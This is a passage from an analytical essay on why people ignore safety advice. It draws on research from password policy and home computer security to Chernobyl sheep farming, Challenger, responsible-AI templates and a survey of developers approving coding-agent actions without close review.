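Suppose the developer works on a system that holds customers' records. Each year there is a 1 in 100 chance that an unread command will delete them, in which case the developer would lose 20 hours and the customers 10,000 hours in total. The developer's expected loss is 12 minutes a year, and the customers' is 100 hours. Spending 33 hours on careful reading would therefore leave the developer worse off but save time overall. Because of that overall saving, Herley's argument does not excuse the developer for not reading, though it may explain why the developer stops.

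Herley used "externalities" in his title mostly to mean the effort that attacks and advice impose on users, rather than the harm that careless users cause to others. He did add up this burden across all users, and his estimate of phishing losses included the banks' losses. He paid much less attention to harm that spreads from one user to another, although one of his examples shows how large it can be. A spam campaign of 350 million messages brought in $2,731 in sales. If 1% of the messages reached an inbox and each took two seconds to deal with, the recipients lost 1,944 hours. Spammers often send messages through hijacked home computers, whose owners lose almost none of that time.

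The argument is also weak for rare catastrophes. An attack that hits 1% of users every year leaves plenty of victims to count. But if a disaster has a one-in-a-million chance of happening each year and would take 100 million hours of people's time, the expected loss is 100 hours a year, yet people could ignore the advice for their whole careers and see nothing go wrong. Many steamboat engineers had drawn the wrong conclusion from this kind of experience.

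Herley conceded that it may be difficult or impossible to design worthwhile advice for very rare attacks. His main examples involved small losses, which banks usually refunded. When losses are not limited in this way, an estimate of average harm that excludes the worst case may omit most of the risk.

### A test with real money

Herley inferred from the costs and benefits of the advice that users were rational. Redmiles, Mazurek and Dickerson (2018), in *Dancing Pigs or Externalities?*, tested how people choose when they know the risk. They gave 150 online workers simulated bank accounts holding up to $5, which the workers could keep. A program "hacked" accounts at random, and anyone whose account was hacked lost all the money in it. Participants knew their chance of being hacked, which was 1%, 20% or 50%, and how much two-factor authentication would protect them. If they turned it on, they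 had to type in a code from a text message at every login.

The researchers valued participants' time at $4.97 an hour and worked out which choice would pay best. In the first round, 48% of participants made that choice, and 58% did in the second.

Many of the mistakes were overcautious. At the lowest risk, the extra login step was never worth the time, yet only 33% of participants declined it in the first round. At the highest risk, it was always worth the time, and 63% used it. People's first-round behavior was the strongest predictor of their second-round behavior.

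The participants responded only roughly to risk and cost, and they tended to stick with their first decision. Outside the laboratory, people rarely know their chance of being hacked, so they may choose even less well. On the other hand, the few dollars at stake in the experiment may not have been enough to make anyone think hard. The participants' tendency to stick with their first choice suggests that a safe default could do more than repeated advice, though the experiment did not test one.

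### The password rules that NIST withdrew

In one well-known case, experts eventually agreed that the advice was not worth following. In 2003 Bill Burr of NIST wrote an appendix on passwords that many organisations copied. According to *Why Your ‘Strong’ Password Isn’t That Strong* (Reilly, 2017), it recommended mixing different kinds of characters and changing passwords every 90 days.

The guidance treated a password's strength as something to calculate. According to Route Fifty's *How strong is your password?* (2005), an attacker was to have no more than one chance in 1,024 of guessing a password during its lifetime at the lowest of the government's assurance levels, and one in 16,384 at the next. These calculations are reliable for passwords that a machine picks at random, but people choose theirs in predictable ways. NIST's *Strength of Passwords* says that someone who wants to use "password"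 is likely to choose "Password1" if the site requires a capital letter and a number, and "Password1!" if it also requires a symbol. Attackers know these habits. People who have to change a password regularly often just increase a number in the old one.

In 2017 NIST told online services that they "should not" require regular password changes. The July 2025 version of the guidance changed this to "shall not", which is binding on any service that claims to conform, and also forbade rules about mixing character types. NIST explained that, on the evidence from databases of stolen passwords, the character rules were less useful than experts first thought and placed a severe burden on users.

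The new rules move much of the work from the user to the service, which must limit wrong guesses, reject common or stolen passwords and allow password managers. Users must still choose a password of at least 15 characters when it is the only login check. Burr, by then retired, said in 2017, "Much of what I did I now regret".

The reversal supports Herley on these particular rules. In 2009 he pointed out that changing a password helps only if the change comes after a thief steals it and before the thief uses it. But he also thought that using one password on several sites added only a minor risk. That judgement looks poor now, because attackers routinely try passwords stolen from one site on others. The reversal also does not show that everyone who ignored the old rules was right, since someone who chose "password" was easy to hack under either set of rules.

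Many organisations were slow to follow the correction. In *Easy Ways to Build a Better P@$5w0rd*, a NIST post about the 2017 rewrite, Mike Garcia recommended long phrases made of ordinary words. One reader replied that websites kept rejecting them, and Garcia agreed that too many sites still used the old approach. Users could not follow the new advice on sites whose operators ignored it.

### Fear without a workable action

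Herley's user compares effort with harm. Psychologists have added a further question, which is whether people believe they can do anything about the danger.

In protection motivation theory, which the psychologist Ronald Rogers proposed in 1975, people decide whether to follow safety advice by judging both the threat and the recommended action. They consider how severe the threat is, how likely it is to affect them, and what they gain by carrying on as before. They also consider whether the recommended action works, whether they are able to do it, and what drawbacks it has.

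A man deciding in the rain whether to move his generator out of the garage may know that carbon monoxide kills and still leave it there, because the garage keeps it dry and safe from thieves. He may also doubt that his extension cord will reach 20 feet, or that he can drag the generator that far. The theory treats the effort Herley describes as a drawback of following advice, but it also covers people who reject useful advice that takes little effort because they think they cannot carry it out.

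If the theory is right, a more alarming leaflet will do little for this man, while a longer cord and a rain cover could do a lot. This prediction is hard to test against behaviour because researchers usually measure the judgements with questionnaires and often measure only intentions as the outcome. For example, *Examining University Students' Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content (AIGC) Verification Intention* (2026) applies the theory to whether students intend to check what an AI system tells them, not whether they do. The theory also has six ingredients, so it is easy to find one that explains almost any decision afterwards.

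The communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model in 1992. It predicts that people first judge the threat and may stop processing the message if the threat seems low. If it seems high, they consider whether they can do something effective about it. Those who think they can will try to control the danger, while the others will try to control their fear instead. *From Emotion to Expression* (2026) says this second group may deny or avoid the message. *The Social and Psychological Impact of Cyber-Attacks* (2019) goes further, stating that they will do the opposite of what the message proposes.

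A tenant on the fourth floor, for example, has nowhere to put a generator 20 feet from the building. A leaflet about deaths from carbon monoxide might lead this tenant to decide the danger is exaggerated. The model's remedy is to offer an action the tenant can take, such as going to a heated shelter, and give the shelter's address.

A stronger warning could therefore have opposite effects on different people. Suppose half of a town feels able to follow some advice and half does not, and 20% of each group follows it. A frightening campaign raises the figure to 40% in the first group and cuts it to 5% in the second. The share of the town following the advice rises only from 20% to 22.5%, so officials might conclude that the campaign hardly affected anyone.

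The evidence that warnings work better when they include a practical action is stronger than the evidence that fear alone backfires. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 127 papers which found that frightening messages generally worked, and worked better when they also explained what to do. In the paper's own experiment with 500 people, detailed warnings about AI health advice reduced trust in the advice more than a standard disclaimer did, but left people no more confident about when to rely on it.

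### Slovic on perceived risk and trust

The psychologist Paul Slovic argued that experts and the public often disagree about risk because they mean different things by the word. Experts tend to mean the expected number of deaths. In *The Risk Game*, Slovic wrote that the public also considers whether a hazard inspires dread, whether people chose it and can control it, whether it could kill many people at once, and whether those who bear the risk also get the benefits.

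Even counting deaths involves a choice of values. Between 1950 and 1970, accidental deaths per ton of coal fell sharply in American mines, but deaths per worker rose slightly. A government that needs a certain amount of coal might prefer the first measure, and a union leader the second.

The way experts present a figure also affects people's choices. In a study that Slovic describes, researchers asked people to imagine having lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. When the researchers gave the chances of survival, 18% chose radiation, compared with 44% when they gave the same figures as chances of dying. The effect was just as strong among doctors.

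On this account, people tend to ignore advice about familiar hazards they feel they control, such as their own generator, and to demand more protection than experts advise from hazards others impose on them, such as a nuclear waste site. Slovic proposed involving the public in assessing risks and deciding what to do about them. He thought that producing more science alone would probably make conflicts worse. Public participation suits a dispute over a waste site, but it is less clear how it would persuade people to move their generators.

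The main objection to Slovic's account is that public fears can direct money to the wrong hazards. Slovic himself reported that the US Environmental Protection Agency had spent most of its recent budget on hazardous waste because the public considered it the most serious environmental threat, while experts were more worried about hazards such as indoor air pollution. Stephen Breyer, a judge who later joined the Supreme Court, blamed public misperception for much excessive regulation and proposed that a small, central group of civil servants set more consistent priorities.

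Slovic was right that such a group would still have to make value judgements, but his statement that there is no such thing as "real risk" goes too far. People's values affect whether they choose to count steamboat deaths per voyage or per passenger mile, but not whether a particular boiler will burst at 200 psi. His account also describes the public as a whole, while researchers on cultural cognition argue that groups with different values fear different things.

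Slovic's other major claim is that trust is much easier to lose than to gain. An accident or a lie is a definite event that makes the news, while good safety management usually produces no event to report. Distrust also tends to sustain itself, because people who distrust an agency avoid the contact that might change their minds. In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, Slovic (1993) argued that conflicts over risk arise because modern democracy, together with technological and social change, systematically destroys trust, not because the public is ignorant or irrational.

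If he is right, even accurate advice will fail when it comes from a distrusted agency, and one cover-up can undo years of good work. Agencies should then put more effort into avoiding breaches of trust than into publicity afterwards, and should give outsiders some power over decisions.

Critics often say that researchers do not agree on what trust means. Cvetkovich and Winter, in *The What, How and When of Social Reliance and Cooperative Risk Management*, accept this criticism and add that the confusion makes it harder to give useful practical advice. For example, residents may think an agency is honest but incompetent, or competent but working for industry. Hiring better engineers might help in the first case but would do little in the second.

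### Sandman's hazard and outrage

Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, summed up similar research for officials in the slogan "Risk = Hazard + Outrage". Hazard, roughly how much harm something is likely to do, is what worries experts, while outrage is what worries the public. Sandman's *Responding to Community Outrage* (1993) lists twenty things that affect outrage, including whether a risk is voluntary, familiar, fair and under one's own control, and whether the people in charge listen.

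Sandman claimed that ranking hazards by how many people they kill each year and by how much they upset people would produce two lists with a correlation of only about 0.2. Deaths would then account for about 4% of the variation in concern (0.2 squared). He concluded that the risks that kill people and the risks that upset them are "completely different". This is a slight overstatement, because a correlation of 0.2 means that deadlier hazards still tend to cause slightly more concern.

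According to Sandman's theory, people will ignore safety advice when the hazard is high but outrage is low. Radon, a natural radioactive gas that seeps into houses, is one of his examples of a hazard that people are slow to test for. It is invisible and comes from the ground, and there is no company to blame. People will also reject reassurance, even if it is correct, when the hazard is low but outrage is high. Officials then need to reduce the outrage by admitting faults, answering complaints and sharing control.

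People can also feel outrage at a safety measure rather than at the hazard. The Evans guard came from distant officials and benefited a single inventor, and an engineer could lose his licence over it. Sandman's list suggests that people would have resisted the guard even if its alloy had worked perfectly.

The main weakness of Sandman's account is that readers cannot check its evidence. His book has no footnotes, most of its cases are anonymous, and he gives no source for the 0.2. His account also assumes that officials know when the hazard is low. Sandman admitted that most experts had been wrong about radiation and the pesticide DDT, and an official who makes the same mistake could use Sandman's methods to calm people who are right to be angry.

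Sandman's book is least useful for apathy, the most common problem with safety guidance. He called apathy people's natural state towards risk and considered it the more important problem, but wrote that "practically nothing" in the book would help a company persuade employees to wear respirators.

### Telling the explanations apart

An agency can find out which explanation fits by changing one thing at a time. For example, an agency that wants people to stop running generators in garages could give some households the usual leaflet and others the same leaflet from the local fire department. If more households in the second group move their generators outside, distrust of the agency was probably part of the problem. It could give a third group the usual leaflet and a free extension cord to test whether lacking a long enough cord was also part of the problem.

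The results would sometimes be hard to interpret. A free cord makes the advice cheaper to follow, but it may also convince people that they can follow it, so if it worked, it would still be unclear whether cost or helplessness had stopped them. Asking people beforehand whether they thought they could move the generator would help distinguish the two. Several causes may also operate at once, as they did on the steamboats, so the predictions below are for cases where one cause dominates.

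| Main cause | What should be observed | What should work | What should do little or backfire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | People who ignore the advice cannot describe the danger or the precaution, and they change once someone tells them | Clear information that reaches them in time | Making the precaution easier without telling people why they need it |
| Cost | People describe the danger correctly but skip the precaution, especially when it is slow or frequent | Fewer and quicker steps, safe defaults, retiring weak advice, targeting people at high risk | More explanation of the danger |
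| Distrust | People know the advice but question the issuer's motives or competence, and the same words work better from someone else | Admitting mistakes, independent checks, sharing control, a messenger people trust | More publicity from the distrusted issuer |
| Helplessness | People are frightened but avoid the subject or deny the danger, and they doubt that they can do what the advice asks | A specific action within their power, with practice or equipment | Stronger warnings with no workable action |

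## Interviews and fieldwork: what people believe and how they work

Besides ignorance, cost, distrust and helplessness, folk explanations can lead people to ignore safety advice. Some people know about a danger and could easily take the precaution, but they believe an explanation that makes it look pointless. Researchers usually find such explanations by asking open questions. To learn whether advice fits a job, they also have to watch people doing it or reconstruct the work from records.

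### Eight folk models of viruses and hackers

For *Folk Models of Home Computer Security*, Rick Wash (2010) interviewed 33 home computer users in the American Midwest, none of whom had training in computer security. In the first round, he asked 23 people what threats they knew of and what they did about them. In the second, he asked the other ten to imagine a specific event, such as learning that a hacker had broken into their computer, and to explain what it would mean. People who are vague about "security" in general often have a definite theory when asked to explain a particular break-in.

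Wash found eight such theories, which he called folk models.

| Folk model | What people believed |
|---|---|
| Viruses are bad | Viruses do harm, but it is unclear how or why |
| Viruses are buggy software | A virus is a badly written program that makes a computer crash or misbehave |
| Viruses cause mischief | Someone writes viruses to annoy people, for example by deleting their files |
| Viruses support crime | Viruses quietly collect personal and financial information for thieves |
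| Hackers are graffiti artists | Young show-offs break into computers to cause damage and impress each other |
| Hackers are burglars | Thieves break into whatever computers they can and look for financial details |
| Hackers go after big fish | Criminals choose victims who are rich or important |
| Hackers are contractors | Skilled people steal large databases on behalf of criminals |

Experts tell everyone to install antivirus software, but the advice makes little sense to someone who thinks viruses are buggy software. Buggy software does nothing until someone installs and runs it, so this person concludes that an owner who avoids strange downloads will never catch a virus, and that antivirus software is just an expense that slows the computer down. The reasoning overlooks only that malicious code can also get in through a web browser flaw without the owner installing anything, and a leaflet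 about how much damage viruses do would not correct that mistake.

The big-fish model makes even more advice look pointless. People who hold it believe that hackers want money and that breaking into a computer takes skill and time, so hackers will pick victims who are worth the trouble. Someone with an ordinary job and a small bank balance then sees no need for strong passwords or prompt updates. But if a program can attack a million computers overnight for $100, each attempt costs a hundredth of a cent, and almost any computer is worth attacking. The reasoning is better suited to a burglar who can rob only one house a night.

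Attackers may hijack a computer to use it rather than to take its owner's money. A botnet is a network of hijacked computers that attackers use together, often to send spam or attack somebody else. Wash argued that botnets are hard to eliminate partly because the folk models don't fully account for them. The owner of a hijacked computer may see no crash, missing files or theft, and so have no reason to suspect anything.

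A wrong model of how something works can still lead people to good decisions. Wash took this point from the anthropologist Willett Kempton, who studied how Americans used their thermostats in the 1980s. A typical home furnace burns at one rate and the thermostat only switches it on and off, so setting it to 90°F will not warm a cold room any faster. Some people thought a thermostat worked like a car's accelerator, so that a higher setting made the furnace burn harder. But they also expected to save fuel by turning the thermostat down at night, and they were right, because a house loses heat roughly in proportion to the difference between indoor and outdoor temperatures. If it is 30°F outside, lowering the indoor temperature from 70°F to 60°F cuts that difference from 40 degrees to 30, and the heat loss by a quarter. Someone who understands how the thermostat works might leave it alone overnight,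 believing that reheating the house would use up the savings.

Officials should find out what a folk model leads people to do before correcting it. A user who thinks viruses come from disreputable websites has an incomplete theory, but talking them out of it may be a bad idea.

Thirty-three interviews can reveal what people believe but are too few to measure precisely how common each belief is. If one person in ten held a belief, 33 random interviews would have about a 3% chance of missing it (0.9³³). But if eight of the 33 people held it, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 41%. Wash also didn't sample at random. He found people through acquaintances and chose them for variety, so his study gives no estimate of how many Americans hold the big-fish belief.

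It is also unclear how much the beliefs drive behaviour. Wash shows people using their models to justify ignoring advice, but people can decide first and justify the decision later. Someone who finds updates annoying has a motive to believe that hackers only care about the rich. If the belief is an excuse, correcting it might only lead the person to find another.

### Cumbrian sheep farmers after Chernobyl

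Unlike home computer users, who rarely meet the experts whose advice they ignore, the hill farmers of Cumbria, in north-west England, met theirs constantly for years. In May 1986 thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident onto British hills. Scientists and politicians dismissed the effects as negligible, but on 20 June the government suddenly banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in parts of the country, including Cumbria, and promised that the ban would last about three weeks. For *Misunderstood misunderstanding*, Wynne interviewed the farmers in depth to learn why they stopped believing officials.

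The promise of three weeks rested on a reasonable calculation. According to Nisbet (2026), in *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK*, a lamb gets rid of about half its caesium every 12 days. The Ministry of Agriculture had found lamb with 1,500 becquerels per kilogram (a becquerel is one radioactive decay per second), and the limit was 1,000. On clean grass, the level after three weeks would be

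1,500 × (1/2)^(21/12) ≈ 450 becquerels per kilogram

Government scientists expected the soil to lock up the caesium, as it does in the alkaline clay soils where researchers had studied it. But the Cumbrian fells have acid, peaty soil, in which caesium stays mobile and plant roots take it up again. Scientists had studied this kind of soil only for physical properties such as erosion. The grass stayed contaminated, the lambs kept eating it, and on 24 July the government extended the ban indefinitely. Wynne puts the number of restricted British farms at over 4,000, while Nisbet gives about 9,000.

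The ban was law, but farmers also received advice on what to do with their lambs while it lasted. From August they could sell contaminated lambs if an inspector marked them with paint, but marked lambs fetched very little. Scientists advised farmers to delay selling, saying contamination would soon fall, and to keep the lambs on the cleaner grass in the valleys. The farmers knew there was hardly any valley grass to spare. One said it would "be reduced to a desert in days", which would also damage the next year's breeding. Some followed the advice anyway, but contamination stayed high, the delay disrupted the whole farming cycle, and these farmers lost their compensation because they had not sold within the set period.

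The scientists' theory worked well enough on lowland farms, where farmers bought marked lambs cheaply, grazed them until the caesium had gone, and sold them at a large profit.

The farmers also knew things that would have improved the research. To test whether spreading bentonite, a clay mineral, on the ground would bind the caesium, scientists fenced sheep into treated and untreated plots. Farmers warned that hill sheep are used to roaming and would lose condition behind a fence, which would spoil the experiment. The scientists ignored them, and later quietly abandoned the trial for the reason the farmers had given.

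Wynne found that the way officials handled their mistakes did as much damage as the mistakes themselves. They had given unqualified assurances and did not admit afterwards that they had been wrong. Farmers also saw how uncertain the measurements were. One described a day when 13 or 14 sheep failed the radiation test, and the inspector then measured them again and got the number down to three. Another recalled an official who expected levels to fall once the sheep were eating imported fodder, and who mentioned straw, which the farmer had never heard of sheep eating.

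By then many farmers privately suspected that the caesium came from Sellafield, the nearby coastal nuclear complex. The farms that stayed under restriction formed a crescent close to it. A reactor there had caught fire in 1957, and the authorities had kept much about the fire secret. Scientists replied that they could identify the source from the ratio of two kinds of caesium. Caesium-134 decays much faster than caesium-137, so old contamination has about ten times as much caesium-137 as caesium-134, while fresh Chernobyl fallout had only about twice as much. They presented this evidence as certain as a fingerprint. They later admitted that only about half the caesium they had measured came from Chernobyl, and the rest from sources including weapons tests and the 1957 fire.

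The farmers' explanation was therefore partly right, although the new figure did not show that Sellafield's routine discharges were to blame. When farmers asked for measurements of the fells from before 1986, to check the claim that there had been no significant contamination, the ministry first sent data from after the accident, then data from the coast. Some farmers took this as proof of a cover-up, but it is at least as likely that nobody had taken those measurements.

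Farmers seldom said any of this in public, because they had relatives and neighbours who worked at Sellafield. Wynne thought an attitude survey would have recorded them as "don't knows". Long interviews can bring out views that people would not share in a survey.

Times Higher Education's *Woolly thinking in the field*, a critical review of a book that used Wynne's study as a model, found it unsurprising that local people struggled with science and distrusted experts. That description fits Cumbria poorly, because the farmers there were right about the grass and the fences. Wynne argued that trust depends on social identity, and that the farmers rejected the experts for threatening their standing as specialists. His interpretation goes further than it needs to, because officials had also made several wrong predictions, cost people a lot of money and failed to apologise, which would be enough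 to destroy almost anyone's trust.

Later events give some support to Wynne. According to Nisbet, farmers came to trust scientists from a local research institute who lived in the area and spoke openly about what they did not know. Farmers also helped the inspectors take measurements and discussed the results with them. Admitting uncertainty therefore seems to have helped these scientists. Nisbet was one of the scientists who later negotiated with the farmers, so she has some stake in this version. But she also reports that deep distrust of central government never went away.

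The last restrictions on sheep ended on 1 June 2012, after 26 years. Officials now based their decision on how much radiation people would get from eating the meat, rather than on whether each sheep was over the limit. They estimated that the most exposed consumers would get at most 0.21 millisieverts a year, compared with a reference level of 1 millisievert. Some Welsh farmers worried that customers might misunderstand the lifting of the controls and stop buying Welsh lamb.

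### The mental models method

The experts' explanation was faulty in Cumbria, but even when experts are right, they need to know where the public's explanation differs from theirs. M. Granger Morgan, Baruch Fischhoff, Ann Bostrom and Cynthia Atman developed a method for finding out, mostly at Carnegie Mellon University. Its premise is that good risk communication requires understanding both the risk and what the audience already believes about it (Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues, 2012, *Mental Models Interviews*). An early application was to radon.

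The work begins with an expert diagram, in which an arrow from one box to another means that the first affects the second. In the diagram for radon, uranium in the ground decays and produces radon gas, which enters a house through cracks in the foundation. The amount indoors depends on how fast the gas enters and how well the house is ventilated. When people breathe it in, radiation from the gas and its decay products can cause lung cancer. The diagram also includes what a householder can do, such as testing the air, sealing cracks or installing a fan.

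Researchers then interview members of the public. They start with a prompt such as "Tell me about radon" and at first follow up only on what the person brings up, because a direct question such as "Does radon come from mining waste?" could plant the idea in someone who had never thought of it. Kara Morgan and Fischhoff (2023), in *Mental Models*, repeat the basic argument for these interviews, that communicators cannot know what information people need without talking to them.

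Next, the researchers compare the interviews with the experts' diagram. They look for links that people leave out or get wrong, and for ideas that the diagram doesn't include. They often follow up with a questionnaire to find out how common each belief is. They write a message only after this, concentrating on the gaps that affect people's decisions, and then test it on readers.

Bostrom, in *Risk Perceptions*, reports that some people thought radon exposure came mainly from industrial or mining waste. Someone who believes this and lives nowhere near a mine has no reason to test the house. The radon interviews also turned up a belief that the gas contaminates a house permanently, as people imagine nuclear waste would. Radon loses half its radioactivity every 3.8 days, so four weeks after the inflow stops, the share of the original gas that remains is

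(1/2)^(28/3.8) ≈ 0.6%

A homeowner who thinks radon contamination is permanent has a good reason not to test, because a high reading would mean owning a house that nobody could fix or sell. A leaflet that only said how many people radon kills would make this homeowner even less willing to test. The homeowner needs to know that radon comes from the ground under ordinary houses and that a contractor can usually fix the problem. Bostrom warned that partial information can increase people's worry without telling them how to control the risk.

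The interviews help only with people who have some idea of the hazard. Bostrom cites a survey in which 39% of people in Georgia had never heard of radon (31% of white people and 60% of others). Many Georgians first needed to be told that radon existed.

The method's main weakness is that it treats the experts' diagram as correct. In June 1986, a diagram by the British government's scientists would have had no arrow leading from peat back into grass, and a researcher would have counted any farmer who expected the problem to last as mistaken. Bostrom acknowledged that it can be hard to tell a misconception from a disagreement. For example, some people say they can feel the electric and magnetic fields when they walk under a power line. She thought this was probably a misconception, because everyday fields are almost never strong enough to feel.

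The other doubt is whether correcting people's beliefs changes anything else. Johnson (1993), in *Advancing Understanding of Knowledge's Role in Lay Risk Perception*, pointed out that nobody had yet explicitly tested how mental models affect risk perception. Studies of factual knowledge were not encouraging. About half of those on nuclear power found that people who knew more supported it, and the rest found no difference or the opposite. In the Carnegie Mellon team's own tests, people who read its radon brochures were better than readers of the government's booklet at working out what someone with a radon problem should do. This is a good result for the method, but it measures understanding and does not show that more of those readers tested their homes for radon.

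### How NASA engineers came to accept a known fault

Interviews about beliefs can miss how a group's standards shift over several years. The best-known study of such a shift is *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) by the sociologist Diane Vaughan. She reconstructed what engineers thought at each stage, mainly from NASA's extensive records but also from interviews.

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Two rubber O-rings should have sealed a joint in one of the booster rockets, but hot gas escaped through it. NASA and Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had known for years that the joint did not work as intended. According to the design, hot gas should never have damaged the rings, but on the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, it burned away about a twentieth of an inch of one.

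The engineers cut more material out of test rings than had been lost in flight. The test rings still sealed, so they concluded that there was a safety margin and that the shuttle could keep flying. After that, damage within the margin no longer surprised them. In January 1985, on the coldest launch up to then, gas got past the first ring in a joint, but the second ring held, and the engineers counted the second ring as part of the margin. At every review they compared the latest damage with what they had already accepted, not with the original design. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. In her account, nobody had to break a rule for it to happen, because the engineers followed all the proper procedures for accepting a risk.

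On the evening before the last launch, Thiokol engineers recommended against launching below 53°F, and the forecast was far colder. NASA managers challenged the evidence, and Thiokol's managers overruled their own engineers. The discussion had concentrated on flights with damaged rings, which showed no obvious pattern with temperature. The presidential commission investigating the accident also included the undamaged flights. All four flights at 63°F or below had ring damage, compared with three of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones was about 1 in 300.

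Vaughan rejected the common view that NASA managers knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to schedule. Her history of the years before the Challenger launch makes a strong case that they came to accept the risk gradually. It is less convincing as an excuse for their conduct on the evening before the launch, when engineers clearly objected and managers asked them to prove that launching was unsafe.

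Her study also starts from a disaster and works backwards. Organisations routinely accept small departures from a design, and most of these never lead to an accident or get studied, so we can't tell from *Challenger* how often accepting a known fault leads to an accident.

### Rules that do not fit the work

NASA's engineers departed from their design gradually and fully documented the changes. In other workplaces, people depart from written rules every day because they could not do their jobs otherwise. For example, railway workers sometimes put pressure on an employer without striking by "working to rule", or following every instruction to the letter, which makes the trains run late.

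In *Working to rule, or working safely?* (2013), a two-part review of research on safety rules, Andrew Hale and David Borys describe two opposed views of such rules. Many managers think that experts can work out the safe way to do a job in advance, so anyone who departs from it is careless or disobedient. Researchers who have watched skilled people at work tend to see rules as incomplete, because workers have to adapt when, for example, a crew is short of a person or a machine doesn't match the manual. Hale and Borys discuss a Dutch railway study in which nearly all the workers thought they could never finish on time if they stuck to the rules.

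If that is the problem, more training or discipline will mostly teach people to hide what they do. Hale and Borys recommended that organisations maintain rules as they maintain equipment. The people who use a rule should help write it and have a known way to ask for an exception. Managers should treat repeated violations as possible evidence that the rule is bad, and change or scrap it if it is. The Treasury could have treated the inspectors' reports on the Evans guard this way.

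However, *Challenger* shows the danger of trusting people's adaptations. A sensible local adjustment and a slow drift towards disaster can look much the same to the people involved, since both have worked every time so far. An open procedure for exceptions helps a little because it leaves a record, but NASA had one and the accident still happened. Noticing drift probably also requires someone outside the team who keeps comparing current practice with the original reason for the rule. Beginners, and anyone facing a rare and deadly situation, may well be better off following the official procedure.

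### Data scientists and responsible AI templates

Many organisations that build AI systems have a responsible AI process, a set of internal templates, checklists and reviews meant to find harms the systems might cause. Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, observed one such process for about 22 hours between April and November 2023. They sat in on three meetings of the governance team that ran it, eight project meetings, and four working sessions between a governance team member and a data scientist. They also interviewed five people and talked informally with two developers.

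The researchers had planned to improve the organisation's templates but found that people were mostly not using them. One data scientist skipped the sections of a design template on fairness and validation and completed only the part on data sources, which she needed for her immediate task. Another team filled in its templates after the work was done, to show clients that it had complied. A developer said she would use them only if she had to. Responsible AI came up once in the project meetings, in passing.

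Lack of information is an unlikely explanation, because the governance team had provided training, step-by-step instructions and personal coaching, and had brought in the researchers as extra help. Time pressure is more plausible, because teams consistently put client deadlines first. By Herley's reasoning, a busy person would skip a form that takes hours and mainly protects strangers.

Folk explanations may also have played a part. When the researchers asked one data scientist about possible concerns, he or she immediately answered that "there are no responsible AI concerns for this project". Nahar and colleagues suspected, but did not test, that news coverage had taught people to equate AI harm with racial and gender bias. Someone who believes this, and whose system uses neither race nor gender, will conclude that there is nothing to look for and so will not think about privacy or safety.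 This resembles the big-fish model, in which ordinary users believe that hackers target other people.

A form can make such a belief easy to act on. In Microsoft's published template, on which the researchers later based a tool, a team goes through a list of fairness goals and writes "N/A" beside any that do not apply. Someone who sincerely believes none apply can finish that part in a minute, and a reviewer will find no blanks.

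The study covers one organisation, and the researchers saw only meetings and working sessions, so they may have missed conversations about harm elsewhere. They were not allowed to record, so they worked from more than 50 pages of notes. They interviewed only three data scientists. They heard similar stories from colleagues at other organisations, but the study cannot show how common skipped or backfilled templates are.

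No one independently checked the projects for harms, so the data scientist who saw no concerns may have been right, at least about that project. The researchers' job was to strengthen the process, which gave them some reason to read a quick "no" as resistance. To test whether seeming irrelevance was the obstacle, the same researchers later ran an experiment that used stories to show practitioners harms their own systems could cause, and looked at whether this changed how they worked.

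## Surveys: what people know, fear and say they do

Among developers who use coding agents, those who know more about the danger do not seem to follow safety guidance more closely, as they should if people ignored it mainly out of ignorance. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 of these developers in August and September 2026, asking how often they approved seven types of agent action, such as running destructive commands or reading files that contain secrets, without close review. 64% often approved at least one type this way.

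Developers who carefully reviewed their agents' code were hardly more careful about reviewing their agents' actions. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Reviewing code doesn't replace reviewing actions, because an agent can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code.

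Developers who knew of problems with agents were not more careful. Of the 147 who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the 46 who reported none. Most respondents were worried. For example, 62% were very or extremely concerned about unsafe commands. More concerned respondents were more likely to take some privacy precautions, such as removing sensitive details from prompts, but no more likely to use safeguards such as restricting the agent's access. The 65 developers whose systems could cause physical, medical or operational harm if they failed reported more approval without close review than the other developers for six of the seven types of action.

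Developers who made a habit of inspecting diffs, which show changes to the code line by line, were less likely to approve four types of action, including destructive commands, without careful review. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check.

### What an odds ratio of 2.76 means

Wu and colleagues express the link between knowing of an incident and approving without close review as an odds ratio. The odds of something are the number of people who do it divided by the number who don't. Among developers who knew of an incident, 103 often approved without close review and 44 did not. Among the others, the numbers were 20 and 26. So

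odds ratio = (103/44) / (20/26) ≈ 3.0

The first group was about 1.6 times as likely to approve without close review (70% against 43%), not three times as likely. Odds ratios exaggerate the difference when the behaviour is common.

The researchers then adjusted for how often and how long respondents had used agents and for where they were recruited, which reduced the odds ratio to 2.76. That would raise the share from 43% to about 68%. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.32 to 5.78, which corresponds to a share of 50% to 82%, so the size of the link is very uncertain.

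Heavy use could still explain part of it. Someone who works with agents all day probably hears about more incidents and gets more approval requests, which gives them more reason to stop reading the requests. The adjustment accounts for this only roughly, because about half of the respondents used agents daily, and a daily user might get ten requests a day or three hundred.

Suppose there are 200 daily users, half of them light users and half heavy. Of the light users, 50% know of an incident and 40% often approve without close review. For heavy users, the figures are 90% and 80%. Within each group, people who know of an incident are just as likely to approve this way as people who don't. But across both groups, 92 of the 140 people who know of an incident (66%) often approve without close review, compared with 28 of the other 60 (47%). The odds ratio is about 2.2, and adjusting for daily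 use would not reduce it, because everyone is a daily user.

Carelessness could also be the cause, because developers who approve carelessly may have more incidents of their own. The survey therefore gives little reason to think that news of incidents makes developers careless. It gives more reason to doubt that such news makes them much more careful, because some other factor would then have to be hiding a large effect.

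### Who answered

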